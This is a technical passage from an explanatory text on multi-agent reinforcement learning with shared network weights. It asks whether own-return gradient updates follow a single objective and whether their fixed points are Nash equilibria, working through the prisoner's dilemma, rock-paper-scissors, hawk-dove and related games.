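In this game, own-return training on shared weights is gradient ascent on the expected number of defections per game. It therefore has an objective, even though it makes every agent worse off by steps that look like improvements. The expected number of defections is 2(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to θ is −2p(1 − p), which is the expected own-return update. Over the two steps in the table, this number rises from 1.00 to 1.24 and then to 1.45.

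Since the gift drops out of the update, the only payoff left for an agent to improve is the 1 it earns by defecting. The sum of this payoff over both agents is the number of defections.

Welfare in the running game is 6 minus twice the number of defections, so an update that raises that number lowers welfare. The update can be described as maximising defections for any size of gift, but as minimising welfare only when the gift is larger than the cost. With a gift of 0.5, for example, welfare is 2 − p, and the same update raises it by lowering p.

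The example proves that the update doesn't climb welfare. It does climb some other objective here, because the policy has a single weight and any continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another function. With several weights, the update may not be the gradient of any objective, and whether it is depends on the game.

### How much of the other's return is enough?

Own-return and sum-of-returns credit are the two ends of a scale. Suppose that the trainer credits each agent with its own return plus w times the other's. Cooperating still costs an agent 1, but it now brings in 3w through the other agent's return. The expected update per unit of p is

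2(3w − 1),

which is −2 at w = 0, +4 at w = 1, and zero at w = 1/3. Below one-third the network learns to defect, and above it to cooperate. No value of w leads to a stable compromise, because neither the cost nor the gift depends on p. At exactly one-third the average update is zero everywhere while single games still move the weight. From p = ½, mutual cooperation raises it by 4 and each of the other three outcomes lowers it by 4/3, so it wanders.

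The scale also includes negative values of w. Subtracting the players' average return, the unsafe baseline from the end of the last section, is equivalent to setting w = −1 and halving the step size. This baseline gives −4 per unit of p, so it pulls towards defection twice as strongly as plain own-return credit.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) derives the same threshold from rational choice rather than gradients. Self-interested players sign a contract to keep a share s of their future rewards and pass on the rest, and the paper looks for the largest s at which cooperating is the better choice whatever the others do. For the running game, that share is 3/4. A player who keeps three-quarters of its own reward and receives a quarter of the other's weighs them in the ratio 3 to 1, which corresponds to w = 1/3. The two methods give the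 same threshold here because the advantage of defecting is the same against a cooperator as against a defector.

With more players, the share that an agent can keep depends on whether its gift is divided among the others or given in full to each. Willis and colleagues construct a three-player game in which cooperation divides the gift of 3 equally between the two others, and the share falls to 3/5. The required w is still one-third, because an agent still gives up 1 to produce 3 for others, but it must now share with more agents. For n players the share is 3/(n + 2), or a quarter with ten. If cooperation instead gave each other agent the full 3, w could fall to 1/(3(n − 1)) and each agent could keep three-quarters regardless of the number of players.

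How much reward players must give up also depends on who receives it. In another three-player game from the same paper, each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle. Equal sharing again requires everyone to give up two-fifths of their reward, but a quarter is enough if each player shares only with the player whose action affects it. A trainer could similarly credit an agent with the returns of the agents its actions can affect. Including other agents' returns would add noise to the update without changing its expected value.

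If each of n agents keeps 1/n of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, every agent receives the group's average return. Training on this average is equivalent to training on the sum of returns with smaller steps, so cooperation in such a dilemma never requires an agent to keep less than 1/n. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many steps and a changing environment, where cooperation can be partial. In one case it describes, agents cooperate fully when the share of their own reward they keep is below a lower threshold, and partially when it is between that threshold and a higher one.

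## Is the update the gradient of any single objective?

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, own-return training maximises defections. Nobody would choose that objective, but it is useful for an update to have one. If an update is the gradient of some function, small steps along it raise that function, so training cannot return to a policy it has left, and a trainer who knows the function can plot it to track training. With more than one weight, there may be no such function.

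### A symmetry test

If the update is the gradient of a function f, its component for weight a is the derivative of f with respect to a. The rate at which that component changes with another weight b is a second derivative of f. Second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, so the component for b must change with a at the same rate. The Jacobian of the update, which is the matrix of all these rates, must therefore be symmetric. Conversely, if the update is smooth and the weights can take any values, a symmetric Jacobian guarantees that f exists, and integrating the update along any path gives the change in f.

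For two agents the expected own-return update is 2∇₁J(θ, θ). A change in θ alters both arguments of J, so the Jacobian is

2(∇₁∇₁J + ∇₁∇₂J).

The first matrix contains second derivatives in one argument only, so it is always symmetric. The update therefore has an objective exactly when the mixed matrix M = ∇₁∇₂J, evaluated with both copies' weights equal to θ, is also symmetric at every θ. Its entry M_ab is the rate at which the effect of an agent's weight a on its own return changes as the other copy's weight b changes, and symmetry requires M_ab = M_ba for every pair of weights.

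The two-move gift game described earlier fails this test. The own effect of giving (probability g) is ½(3r′ − 1), and that of repaying (probability r) is −½g′, where primes mark the other copy's probabilities. The first rises by 3/2 for each unit of r′, while the second falls by 1/2 for each unit of g′. M would be symmetric only if these two rates were equal. Logistic weights multiply both rates by the same positive factor, so they remain unequal.

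A loop through the possible policies shows why the update is not the gradient of any single objective. The table gives the total of the own effects along each leg of the loop, starting from a network that never gives but would always repay.

| Change to the shared policy | Sum of own effects | Actual return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start at g = 0, r = 1 | | 0 |
| Raise g to 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Lower r to 0 | +½ | 1 |
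| Lower g to 0 | +½ | 0 |
| Raise r to 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the own effect were the gradient of some function f, the middle column would list the changes in f. Those changes add up to 2, but the policy ends where it started, and f can't have two values at the same policy, so no such f exists. The own effect can have a nonzero total around a loop because it leaves out the cross effect.

Training doesn't complete this loop, because nothing in the game raises repayment again after it falls. An update that isn't the gradient of any single objective may still converge.

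Asymmetry can also arise without other agents. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) applies the same test to a common update for a single agent with discounted rewards, which count for less the later they come. For every discount factor below 1, the paper constructs an environment and a two-weight policy for which the update is not the gradient of any function, even within a small region of the weights. The results below assume that each agent's term is the exact gradient of its own expected return, so any asymmetry comes from the other copies.

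### Games that have an objective

With a single weight, as in the running game, M is a single number and there is always an objective.

The same is true of every symmetric game in which the agents see nothing and choose once between two actions, however many weights the network has. All those weights act through one probability p. Let D(p) be the advantage of the first action over the second when the other copies use p. Then the function

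f(p) = ∫₀ᵖ D(t) dt

has the own effect as its gradient. Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, gives this formula for population games, in which a very large number of agents each choose an action and the payoffs depend on how many choose which. His results carry over to shared weights because a copy that samples its action from the shared policy is like an opponent drawn at random from a population with the same proportions.

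One of his examples shows how much such an objective can differ from the agents' actual return. When both agents choose the first action, each gets 4, and when both choose the second, each gets 2. When they differ, the agent that chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 3. The advantage of the first action is D(p) = 3p − 2, so the update lowers p whenever p is below 2/3. As p falls from 0.6 to 0, the objective f rises steadily, but the return per agent, 3p² − p + 2, falls from 2.48 to 1.92 and then recovers to 2. The best return, 4, is at p = 1, where f is lower than at p = 0.

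For games with more actions, the most useful condition, from Monderer and Shapley's *Potential Games* (1996), is that the game has a potential. When two agents choose their policies θ and φ separately, a potential is a single function P(θ, φ) that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Agent 1's own effect is then the derivative of P with respect to θ, and agent 2's is the derivative with respect to φ. With shared weights, the own-return update is the sum of these derivatives at φ = θ, which by the chain rule is the gradient of P(θ, θ).

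Suppose two warehouse robots each choose one of three corridors. Choosing corridor i lowers a robot's return by bᵢ for travel time, and if both robots choose it, each loses a further cᵢ. A potential for this game is minus the travel losses of both robots, minus cᵢ once if they collide in corridor i. It includes cᵢ only once because a robot that switches corridors to avoid a collision saves only its own cᵢ. Welfare includes cᵢ twice because both robots lose it. Training each robot on its own return therefore does have a single objective in this game, but that objective gives collisions half the weight they have in welfare.

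If both agents always receive the same payoff, that payoff is itself a potential, and the update climbs the average return.

The converse is false, because the shared update can be the gradient of an objective even when the game between separate agents has no potential. Suppose a policy is an angle on a dial, and an agent at angle θ facing one at angle φ has expected return sin(θ − φ), so it does best a quarter-turn ahead of the other. A potential for separate agents would require the mixed second derivatives of their returns to be equal, but agent 1's is sin(θ − φ) and agent 2's is −sin(θ − φ). When the agents share θ, their angles are always equal and both derivatives are zero. The update is then 2 at every angle, which is the gradient of 2θ.

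That objective is of little use because it measures how many times the dial has turned. The dial turns forever at a steady rate, and both agents always get zero. The guarantee for a single weight is therefore weaker than it sounds. Different weights can produce the same policy, so the objective can keep rising while the policy repeats the same cycle.

### Rock-paper-scissors

The same chase occurs in rock-paper-scissors, with three ordinary actions. A win gives a return of 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose the shared policy moves gradually from pure rock to pure paper. When it plays paper with probability t and rock otherwise, the expected return against it is 1 − t for paper and −t for rock, so paper is always better by exactly 1. Over the whole move, the own effects add up to a gain of 1 for each agent. Moving from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock adds another 1 each time,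 so the gains total 3 when the policy returns to where it began.

Every leg of this loop is strictly uphill, so the failure is more serious than in the gift game, where one leg was flat. Even if the update matched the gradient of some function f only in direction and not in length, f would have to rise all the way around the loop, which is impossible because it must end at the value where it started. Changing the step size from place to place therefore cannot turn the update into the gradient of an objective here.

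Networks usually produce the three probabilities with a softmax, which never gives an action probability 1. But the argument also works on a smaller triangle of policies that a softmax can reach, whose corners each give one action probability 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. From the rock corner to the paper corner, paper's expected return is ½ higher than rock's, and a probability of ½ shifts from rock to paper. The gain is therefore ¼ per leg and ¾ per loop.

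Each agent's expected return stays at 0 throughout. The sum-of-returns update is zero, as in every zero-sum game, but the own-return update still changes the network. At the rock corner of the smaller triangle, paper earns ½ on average, rock 0 and scissors −½, so the network learns to play more paper and less scissors.

### A condition on the payoff table

The loop argument gives a test that needs only the payoffs. Write a_ij for the payoff of action i against action j. As the policy shifts from pure i to pure j, the advantage of j over i changes in a straight line from a_ji − a_ii to a_jj − a_ij, so the gain on this leg is the average of the two. Adding the legs from i to j, j to k and k back to i cancels the diagonal entries and leaves a loop gain of

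½[(a_ji + a_kj + a_ik) − (a_ij + a_jk + a_ki)].

The update has an objective exactly when this is zero for every three actions:

a_ij + a_jk + a_ki = a_ji + a_kj + a_ik.

In rock-paper-scissors, the two sides of the condition are −3 and 3, which gives the loop gain of 3 found above. The condition assumes a two-player game in which both players choose once, at the same time, and a network that can produce every mixture of the actions. A network that can produce only some mixtures may satisfy the condition even when the table does not, because the loops that violate it may lie outside the network's range.

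Sandholm proves a more general version for population games and traces it to Hofbauer (1985) and to Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Theory of Evolution and Dynamical Systems* (1988). He also gives an equivalent form, in which a game meets the condition if its table is symmetric after you subtract the row and column averages from each entry and add back the average of the whole table. For two-player games of this kind, the same condition determines whether separate agents have a potential, so the converse that failed for the dial holds here.

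The subtraction removes exactly the information that own-return training ignores. Each column of the table lists an agent's payoffs against one fixed action of the other agent. Adding 10 to a whole column is equivalent to giving the first agent 10 whenever the other takes that action. This changes neither the test result nor the potential, though it may change welfare greatly. Sandholm makes the general point that a potential defined on the possible policies contains only the differences in payoff between actions, not their average level.

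### Splitting the Jacobian into two parts

A game can also lie between the extremes of the corridors and rock-paper-scissors. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) consider players with separate weights, each following the gradient of its own loss. They see no reason to expect the combined update to be the gradient of a single function, and they separate the part that behaves like a gradient from the part that doesn't. To do this, they write the Jacobian H of the combined update as the sum of a symmetric matrix S = ½(H + Hᵀ) and an antisymmetric matrix A = ½(H − Hᵀ), where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged. Any square matrix can be split this way.

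If A is zero everywhere, the game has a potential, and training follows the potential's gradient. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics. They prove that the length of the update stays constant along the path in such games. In their simplest example, one player adjusts x to lower xy while the other adjusts y to lower −xy. With infinitesimally small steps, the pair (x, y) circles the origin at a fixed distance.

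Most games have both a symmetric part, S, and an antisymmetric part, A. Close to a fixed point, a small displacement u produces an update of about Hu. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that A contributes nothing to the component of Hu along u. Only S can therefore push the weights directly back towards the fixed point or away from it, while A pushes them at right angles to u. Mathematicians often judge the balance between S and A from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, whose imaginary parts indicate rotation. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2020) describes a spectrum from cooperative games, with large real and small imaginary parts, to adversarial games, where the imaginary parts are large and the real parts small. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (Lorraine,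 Vicol and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single loss always gives real eigenvalues because its Jacobian is symmetric.

With shared weights, the Jacobian of the own-return update for two agents is 2(∇₁∇₁J + M), so its antisymmetric part is M − Mᵀ. The update can still rotate if the network has more than one weight. Suppose one network holds both x and y from the example above, and a coin toss decides which seat each copy takes. The expected update is then (−y, x), which is the same circular motion as before, but within a single parameter vector.

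The update itself also divides in a way that shows where the rotation comes from:

2∇₁J = (∇₁J + ∇₂J) + (∇₁J − ∇₂J).

The first bracket is the gradient of J(θ, θ), the return per agent, so it always passes the symmetry test. The second is the update under the unsafe average-return baseline, which rewards an agent for outscoring the other. Any failure of the test therefore comes from this competitive part. In the running game the brackets are +2 and −4 per unit of p, which add up to the −2 found earlier.

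But competition doesn't always cause rotation. It can't in the running example, which has only one weight. Letcher and colleagues give a zero-sum example with two weights. One player controls x and has loss x² + y², and the other controls y and has loss −(x² + y²). Neither player's weight affects the other's slope, so the game has the potential x² − y².

The split also suggests a remedy for rotation. Symplectic gradient adjustment, an algorithm proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues, multiplies the update by Aᵀ and adds a multiple of the result to the original update. Where the original update circles a fixed point, the added term points inwards. *MultiLRSGA* (Foglia, Colao and Borzì, 2026) extends a version of this method that needs less computation from two players to any number. It estimates the second derivatives from the differences between successive gradients instead of computing them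 exactly. The paper proves that the method converges to a stable equilibrium if it starts close enough, the estimates are accurate enough and the step sizes are suitable.

Beyond the proof, they offer little evidence. In one test with three players, four parameters and a single starting point, both their method and plain gradient descent reached the equilibrium, but their method was faster and oscillated less. They warn that the matrices of estimates may be too large for neural networks. For a shared network with a million weights, a full matrix would have a trillion entries.

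The adjustment does not make own-return training cooperative. The adjusted update is zero only where the original update is zero, so the fixed points are the same. In the running game, A is zero, so the adjustment has no effect and the network still learns to defect.

### Why a return curve does not measure progress

Trainers usually follow a run by plotting the average return. In single-agent training on expected return, this is the objective, and a long decline means something is wrong, perhaps too large a step size. When shared weights are trained on each agent's own return, the average return can fall even though every step follows the update rule exactly, as in the running game. In the zero-sum games that Liu and colleagues used for language models, the two players' average return is always zero, whether or not the model improves.

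The curve can also go up and down indefinitely. If we add a gift to the dial game that depends on the other agent's position, an agent's return becomes sin(θ − φ) + 10 cos φ. The gift doesn't change the own effect, so the dial turns exactly as before. But the return per agent is now 10 cos θ, which swings between 10 and −10 on every turn. A trainer who looked only at the rising half would conclude that training was working, and would look for a bug during the falling half. A trainer who kept the version with the highest average return would be selecting for welfare, although the update does not.

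A trainer can still measure how far a policy is from equilibrium without a single objective, so Letcher and colleagues' conclusion that there is no way to measure progress is too strong. But the obvious substitutes for the return curve are poor. One is to let the new version play one seat against the previous version in all the others. This checks the improvement the update is supposed to make, and in the dial game it shows a small gain at every step. Those gains don't accumulate, because after a full turn the network has the policy it started with.

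A better measure, based on the best-reply test that Albrecht and colleagues describe, is the amount by which the best reply beats the current policy. This gap is zero only at an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors it is 1 for a network that always plays rock, ½ at a corner of the smaller triangle and 0 when all three actions are equally likely. In the dial game without gifts it stays at 1, which correctly shows that the turning brings the network no closer to an equilibrium. For a large network, measuring the gap takes a lot of compute because finding a best reply requires training a second policy. If that training doesn't find the best reply, the measured gap is too small.

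## Are its fixed points symmetric Nash equilibria?

A fixed point is a setting of the shared weights at which the expected own-return update is zero or points only outside the allowed range. For n agents in a symmetric game the update is n∇₁J, so when it is zero, ∇₁J is zero too. By symmetry, no agent can then gain to first order by slightly changing its own weights while the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium requires more, namely that no agent can gain by a change of any size. In some games the two conditions are equivalent, but in others training can settle at a point where every agent could gain by changing its weights alone.

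### One-shot games

Suppose that the agents choose once, at the same time, and that the trainable numbers are the action probabilities themselves. If a step takes the probabilities outside the allowed range, the trainer moves them back to the nearest valid policy. Write x for one agent's probabilities, y for the policy of all the others, and u_a(y) for the expected payoff of action a against them. Then

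J(x, y) = Σ_a x_a · u_a(y).

The others' probabilities may enter in a complicated way, but the agent's own enter linearly. The slope of a straight line at one point gives its change over any distance, so for a change of any size from x to x′

J(x′, x) − J(x, x) = (x′ − x) · u(x).

A fixed point requires the right-hand side to be zero or negative for every x′, and a Nash equilibrium requires the same of the left-hand side. The two conditions are therefore identical, so every fixed point is a symmetric Nash equilibrium.

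In the running game, the update is −2 per unit of p at every p, so it can stop only at the limit p = 0, which is mutual defection.

In other games, the shared update has several fixed points. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a vote among three players, who each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the odd one out loses 1. When each of the others chooses 1 with probability p, choosing 1 earns p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1 more on average than choosing 0. The update stops at p = 0, ½ and 1, and all three are equilibria.

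Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that at least one symmetric equilibrium always exists if the numbers of players and actions are finite. Ge and colleagues object that this means little to an individual player, who has no reason to assume that the others are playing the same equilibrium. The objection doesn't apply during training on shared weights, because the other players are copies, but it does apply when the trained network plays against opponents that aren't copies. For example, a network that has learned to always choose 0 loses 1 in every vote against two opponents who always choose 1, even though everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are both equilibria.

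### Games with several steps

In longer games an agent's return is no longer linear in its policy, because the probability of an episode includes the product of the agent's action probabilities at many steps. A policy change that has no effect on the return by itself may therefore raise the return when combined with another change.

Suppose each agent stands in front of its own door. Opening the door gives a reward of −1, and behind it are two buttons, one with a reward of 3 and the other with a reward of 0. An agent that opens the door with probability o, and would then press the good button with probability b, has an expected return of o(3b − 1). The policy o = b = 0 is a fixed point, because raising o alone lowers the return and raising b alone has no effect while the door stays closed. But setting both to 1 would raise the agent's return from 0 to 2, so this fixed point is not a Nash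 equilibrium.

The trap disappears if a few episodes start behind the door. The update then raises b even if the agent never opens the door, and once b exceeds 1/3, opening the door gives a higher return than leaving it closed.

Zhang, Ren and Li (2021), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, proved that this remedy works in general. A stochastic game moves between states, and both the rewards and the next state depend on everyone's actions. Their theorem makes first-order stationary policies, which are the fixed points of gradient training, equivalent to Nash equilibria under four conditions:

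- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Every agent sees the current state.
- The policy has a separate adjustable probability for each action in each state.
- Every state occurs with positive probability, whatever policies the agents use.

The proof holds the other agents' policies fixed, so their random choices become part of the environment and the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. A new policy can raise this agent's return only if, in some state, it shifts probability towards actions that are better than the old policy's average there. Such an action also appears in the gradient at the old policy, weighted by how often the old policy visits the state. The gain from any new policy is therefore at most the largest first-order gain times the largest ratio, over all states, of the new policy's visit frequency to the old policy's. If the largest first-order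 gain is zero, no new policy can raise the agent's return. The bound fails only if the old policy never visits some state, as happened at the door, because the ratio then divides by zero.

With a single agent, the same inequality proves that every stationary policy is optimal. Zhang, Ren and Li point out that with several agents it proves only that stationary policies form an equilibrium, because it compares one agent's policies while the others' policies stay fixed.

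The result is for agents with separate parameters, but in a symmetric game it carries over to shared ones. When all agents use the same policy, they all have the same gradient, so the sum of the gradients has a positive component along an allowed change exactly when each agent's gradient does. But neural networks break the third condition, because one weight affects the probabilities in many states. The second condition usually fails too, because agents often see only part of the state.

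### Why a softmax network can stop at any pure action

Even in a one-shot game, the way a network turns weights into probabilities creates additional fixed points. The logistic function in the running game multiplies the update by p(1 − p), and the softmax, which generalises it to more actions, also multiplies the update by the action probabilities. At p = 1 this factor makes the update zero, although either agent would gain 1 by defecting, so full cooperation is a fixed point but not an equilibrium.

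*On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) shows that this happens at every pure policy, meaning one that never randomises. In its formula, the update for an action is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average. Unused actions have probability zero, and an action that the policy always takes has advantage zero because its return is the average. The update is therefore zero for every action, however good the unused ones may be.

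To tell equilibria from other stationary points, they use a number c, the lowest probability that an agent gives to its best replies in any state. They prove that, in games with a potential, c is 1 at equilibria and 0 at all other stationary points. In the running example, c is the probability of defecting, 1 − p.

Away from fixed points, c determines how reliably a small gradient indicates that the policy is near equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues bound the gain from the best lone deviation by the length of the gradient times a factor that grows as 1/c, so the bound is weak where best replies are rare. In the running game, the expected update is about −0.02 at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01, but a lone defector would gain 0.99 at the first and only 0.01 at the second. A trainer who stops a run because the gradient is small could therefore end up with a policy almost as far from equilibrium as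 the game allows.

Full cooperation is unstable because the expected update lowers p from every value below 1, and a logistic function with a finite weight is always below 1. But p falls slowly when it starts close to 1. With the step size used earlier, p takes about 55 updates to fall to ½ from 0.99 and about 500 from 0.999.

### A stable point that every agent would leave

With a softmax policy, some fixed points are not Nash equilibria, though these can be unstable, as full cooperation is. If an agent's return is nonlinear in its own choice, training can also converge to a point where any deviation by a single agent would increase that agent's return.

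Suppose that an action is a number between −1 and 1, and that the network outputs this number without randomising. An agent that chooses x against one that chooses y gets

J(x, y) = x² − 3xy.

An agent generally earns a higher return from extreme choices, especially on the opposite side of 0 from the other agent. The own effect is 2x − 3y, which becomes −x when both copies use x, so the update pulls the shared number towards 0 from either side and keeps it there. At 0 both agents get 0. If only one of them moved to x, it would get x², which is positive in both directions and reaches 1 at the ends of the range. The slope at 0 is zero because 0 is an agent's worst choice when the other agent stays at 0.

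The point is stable because the copies can't deviate alone. Let J₁₁ be the curvature of an agent's return in its own choice, and J₁₂ the rate at which the marginal effect of that choice changes with the other copy's choice. If J₁₁ is positive, an agent could raise its return by a small deviation alone, but training on shared weights is still stable if J₁₁ + J₁₂ is negative. Here J₁₁ is 2 and J₁₂ is −3. An agent's move away from 0 increases its gain from moving further, but the other copy moves in the same direction, which reduces that gain by more.

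Two separate networks would leave the point. When each follows its own gradient, the sum x + y shrinks at rate 1 while the difference x − y grows at rate 5. If they start at 0.01 and −0.01, they end at 1 and −1, and each gets 4. A shared network can't leave this way because x and y are the same number, so their difference stays at zero.

The same situation arises in adaptive dynamics, a theory of how traits evolve through small mutations. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory's standard assumptions. All members of a population have the same trait until one slightly different mutant appears, and the mutant either dies out or replaces everyone before the next one appears. The mutant's invasion fitness is its payoff against the residents minus the residents' payoff against each other. Evolution follows the derivative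 of invasion fitness with respect to the mutant's trait, evaluated where the mutant's and residents' traits are equal. This derivative is the own effect, and a mutant that takes over corresponds to a training step that every copy adopts.

In the example, a mutant x′ among residents x has the invasion fitness

(x′ − x)(x′ − 2x).

If the residents are at 0.5, mutants slightly below 0.5 can invade and those slightly above it can't, so the trait falls. Once it reaches 0, the invasion fitness is x′², so mutants on both sides can invade. The population may then split into two types, one on each side of 0, which is why biologists call such a point a branching point. Agents that share weights resemble a population that reaches a branching point but cannot split.

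This is consistent with the result for one-shot games, which relied on freely chosen probabilities. If the network could randomise between −1 and 1, playing each with probability one half would be a symmetric equilibrium. Against that mixture, any choice x earns x² on average, so −1 and 1 are both best replies, and each agent gets an average of 1. Many trainers allow a more limited kind of randomness, sampling the action from a bell curve centred on the network's output. If the curve has standard deviation σ and stays well inside the limits, the expected return is x² + σ² − 3xy. When σ is fixed, the output still settles at 0. When the network can adjust σ, the own effect on σ is 2σ, so training makes the actions more random, and the copies begin to act differently because their random draws differ, even though their weights are the same.

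Even if J₁₁ is negative, a fixed point may be only a local optimum, where an agent that deviates alone loses from small changes but gains from a large one. Zhang, Ren and Li cite a proof by Mazumdar and colleagues (2020) that one-shot games with continuous actions can have such points.

### When the agents have different roles

In a symmetric game all the agents' gradients are equal at a shared policy, so their sum is zero only if each of them is. Agents in different roles can have gradients that cancel. Suppose that each agent chooses a number and that their returns are

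−(θ₁ − 1)² and −(θ₂ + 1)².

The agent in role 1 gets its highest return by choosing 1, and the agent in role 2 by choosing −1. If a single number θ sets both choices, the update is −2(θ − 1) − 2(θ + 1) = −4θ. Training stops at θ = 0, where role 1's contribution of +2 cancels role 2's of −2. Both agents get −1 there, but either could get 0 by changing its choice alone, so this fixed point is not a Nash equilibrium. Training on the sum of returns would also stop at 0, because neither agent's choice affects the other's return, so own-return credit is not the cause.

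Vadori and colleagues nevertheless found a game in which such a point is an equilibrium. This is the higher-level game of the two chess programs, where two outside players each submit a complete policy. The first player's payoff is V̂(π₁, π₂), the average return from the paper's Proposition 1. A policy is a *shared equilibrium* if, when both players submit it, neither would gain by switching to another.

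In the example, a player who submits θ will land in either role with equal probability and expects

−½(θ − 1)² − ½(θ + 1)² = −θ² − 1.

This is largest at θ = 0, whatever the other player submits, so the compromise is the best choice for a player who must commit to one number before learning their role.

Shared equilibrium gives a meaning to fixed points in games that are not symmetric, but its guarantee is weaker than that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. It doesn't rule out that an agent that already knows its role could gain by deviating. Curvature also remains a problem. Vadori and colleagues motivate the definition by arguing that a policy is an equilibrium if no single player can improve on it. That is true, but a zero gradient rules out only first-order improvements. In the game with return x² − 3xy, V̂ equals J, and the shared network stops at 0 although 0 isn't a shared equilibrium.

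Including each agent's role in the network's input can restore the stronger guarantee. Terry and colleagues prove that one policy can reproduce any collection of individual policies if each agent's observation identifies that agent. Vadori and colleagues show in their later paper that if each agent also has its own block of weights, shared equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game.

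Their proof compares one agent's gain with the average. If some agent could gain by deviating alone, a player in the higher-level game can submit a policy that changes only that agent's part. The draw picks that agent with probability 1/n, so the player gains 1/n of what the agent would gain, and the original policy wasn't a shared equilibrium. Conversely, if some new submission raises the average over agents, at least one agent's return must be higher. That agent could have made its part of the change alone, so the original policies were not a Nash equilibrium. With the role as an input, the network in the example learns to output 1 in role 1 and −1 in role 2.

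Often the network receives a description of the agent, called its type, instead of the agent's number. In the simulated currency market, a dealer's type can include its aversion to risk, and the simulation draws a new type for each episode. Economists call a game with privately known random types a Bayesian game, and a policy in such a game maps each possible type to behaviour. Vadori and colleagues conclude that shared equilibria then essentially coincide with symmetric Bayesian Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing its own policy. They assume that two dealers with the same type and history should behave alike. This makes learning efficient, because experience with one dealer also trains the network for similar ones, but it excludes equilibria in which identical dealers specialise.

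### What the network can express

The equilibrium condition compares a policy with every alternative, but training can only move among the policies that the network can produce. A fixed point is therefore at best an equilibrium among those policies.

Consider a network for rock-paper-scissors that plays rock with probability r and must divide the remaining probability equally between paper and scissors. Against an opponent with the same restriction, rock earns 0 on average because it beats scissors as often as it loses to paper. An equal mixture of paper and scissors also earns 0. The update is therefore zero at every r, and no restricted policy can gain against another. But an unrestricted opponent that always plays paper earns an average of (3r − 1)/2 per round, which is 1 if the network always plays rock. Only r = 1/3 is an equilibrium of the unrestricted game.

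The best-reply test from the previous section may miss this. If the trainer searches for a best reply by training a second network of the same design, it will find no improvement at any r. The test is informative only if the challenger can do things that the tested policy can't.

Sometimes the trainer imposes a restriction on purpose. The sample-based version of Zhang, Ren and Li's algorithm mixes every policy with a fraction α of uniformly random play, so that each action occurs often enough for the trainer to estimate its value. In the running game with α = 0.1, the probability of cooperating can't fall below 0.05. The update lowers the probability to that limit and stops there, although an agent free to defect every time would gain 0.05. A smaller α brings the fixed point closer to equilibrium but requires more samples, so Zhang, Ren and Li set α in proportion to the accuracy they want.

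### Equilibria that shared weights exclude

Some games have equilibria in which identical agents act differently. A standard example is the hawk-dove game, in which two agents compete for a resource and each either fights for it (hawk) or gives way (dove).

| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Agent plays dove** | 0 | 1 |

In the hawk-dove game, the best reply to hawk is dove and the best reply to dove is hawk, so one hawk and one dove form a Nash equilibrium. Two copies of a network with the same weights and no information to tell them apart can play this pair only by chance in a single game.

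When the other copy plays hawk with probability h, hawk earns 2 − 3h and dove earns 1 − h, so hawk's advantage is 1 − 2h. The update raises h when it is below ½ and lowers it when it is above ½, so training settles at h = ½. Unlike the branching point, this is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, because each agent earns 0.5 whichever action it plays and can't gain by deviating alone.

Separate learners can still leave this equilibrium. Suppose one starts with a hawk probability of 0.51 and the other with 0.49. Playing hawk then earns the first learner 0.02 more than playing dove, because its opponent is slightly more peaceful, and earns the second 0.02 less. Their policies move apart, which increases both differences, until one always plays hawk and gets a return of 2 while the other always plays dove and gets 0. Their average return of 1 is twice what the shared network gets, but the dove gets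 less than it would if both played hawk half the time.

A potential explains both outcomes. If the two agents play hawk with probabilities h₁ and h₂, the function

h₁(1 − h₂) + h₂(1 − h₁)

is a potential, and it equals the probability that the two agents act differently. Separate learners can raise it to 1 by specialising. For a shared network it is 2h(1 − h), and the most that any h can achieve is ½.

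Zhang, Ren and Li prove that in stochastic games with a non-constant potential, any equilibrium in which every action has positive probability is a saddle point, so the potential rises in some direction away from it. Separate learners are therefore unlikely to stay there. In hawk-dove, that direction raises one agent's hawk probability and lowers the other's. Agents with shared weights have a single hawk probability and can't move that way, so the equilibrium is stable for them.

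The copies can specialise if they receive different inputs. Suppose a coin toss before each game labels one copy A and the other B, and each copy receives its label as input. The network then has one hawk probability for each label, and the update moves these probabilities as it would move the policies of two separate learners. A small initial difference grows until the network plays hawk on one label and dove on the other. Each copy gets 2 in half of its games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1. Both copies follow the same rule, so this is a symmetric equilibrium of the game with labels.

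## Does training reach such a point?

Every symmetric game with finitely many players and actions has a symmetric equilibrium, but training may not find it. In the running game, own-return training moves steadily towards mutual defection. In rock-paper-scissors, it circles the equilibrium and, with fixed-size steps, drifts away from it. In 2020, Vadori and colleagues proved a convergence theorem whose main condition holds in the running game but fails in rock-paper-scissors.

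### A score that every improvement raises

They call the condition extended transitivity. An agent that deviates alone from policy x to policy y gains J(y, x) − J(x, x). A game is extended transitive if there is a bounded function T of the policy such that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 for which, whatever x and y are,

if J(y, x) − J(x, x) > ε, then T(y) − T(x) > δ.

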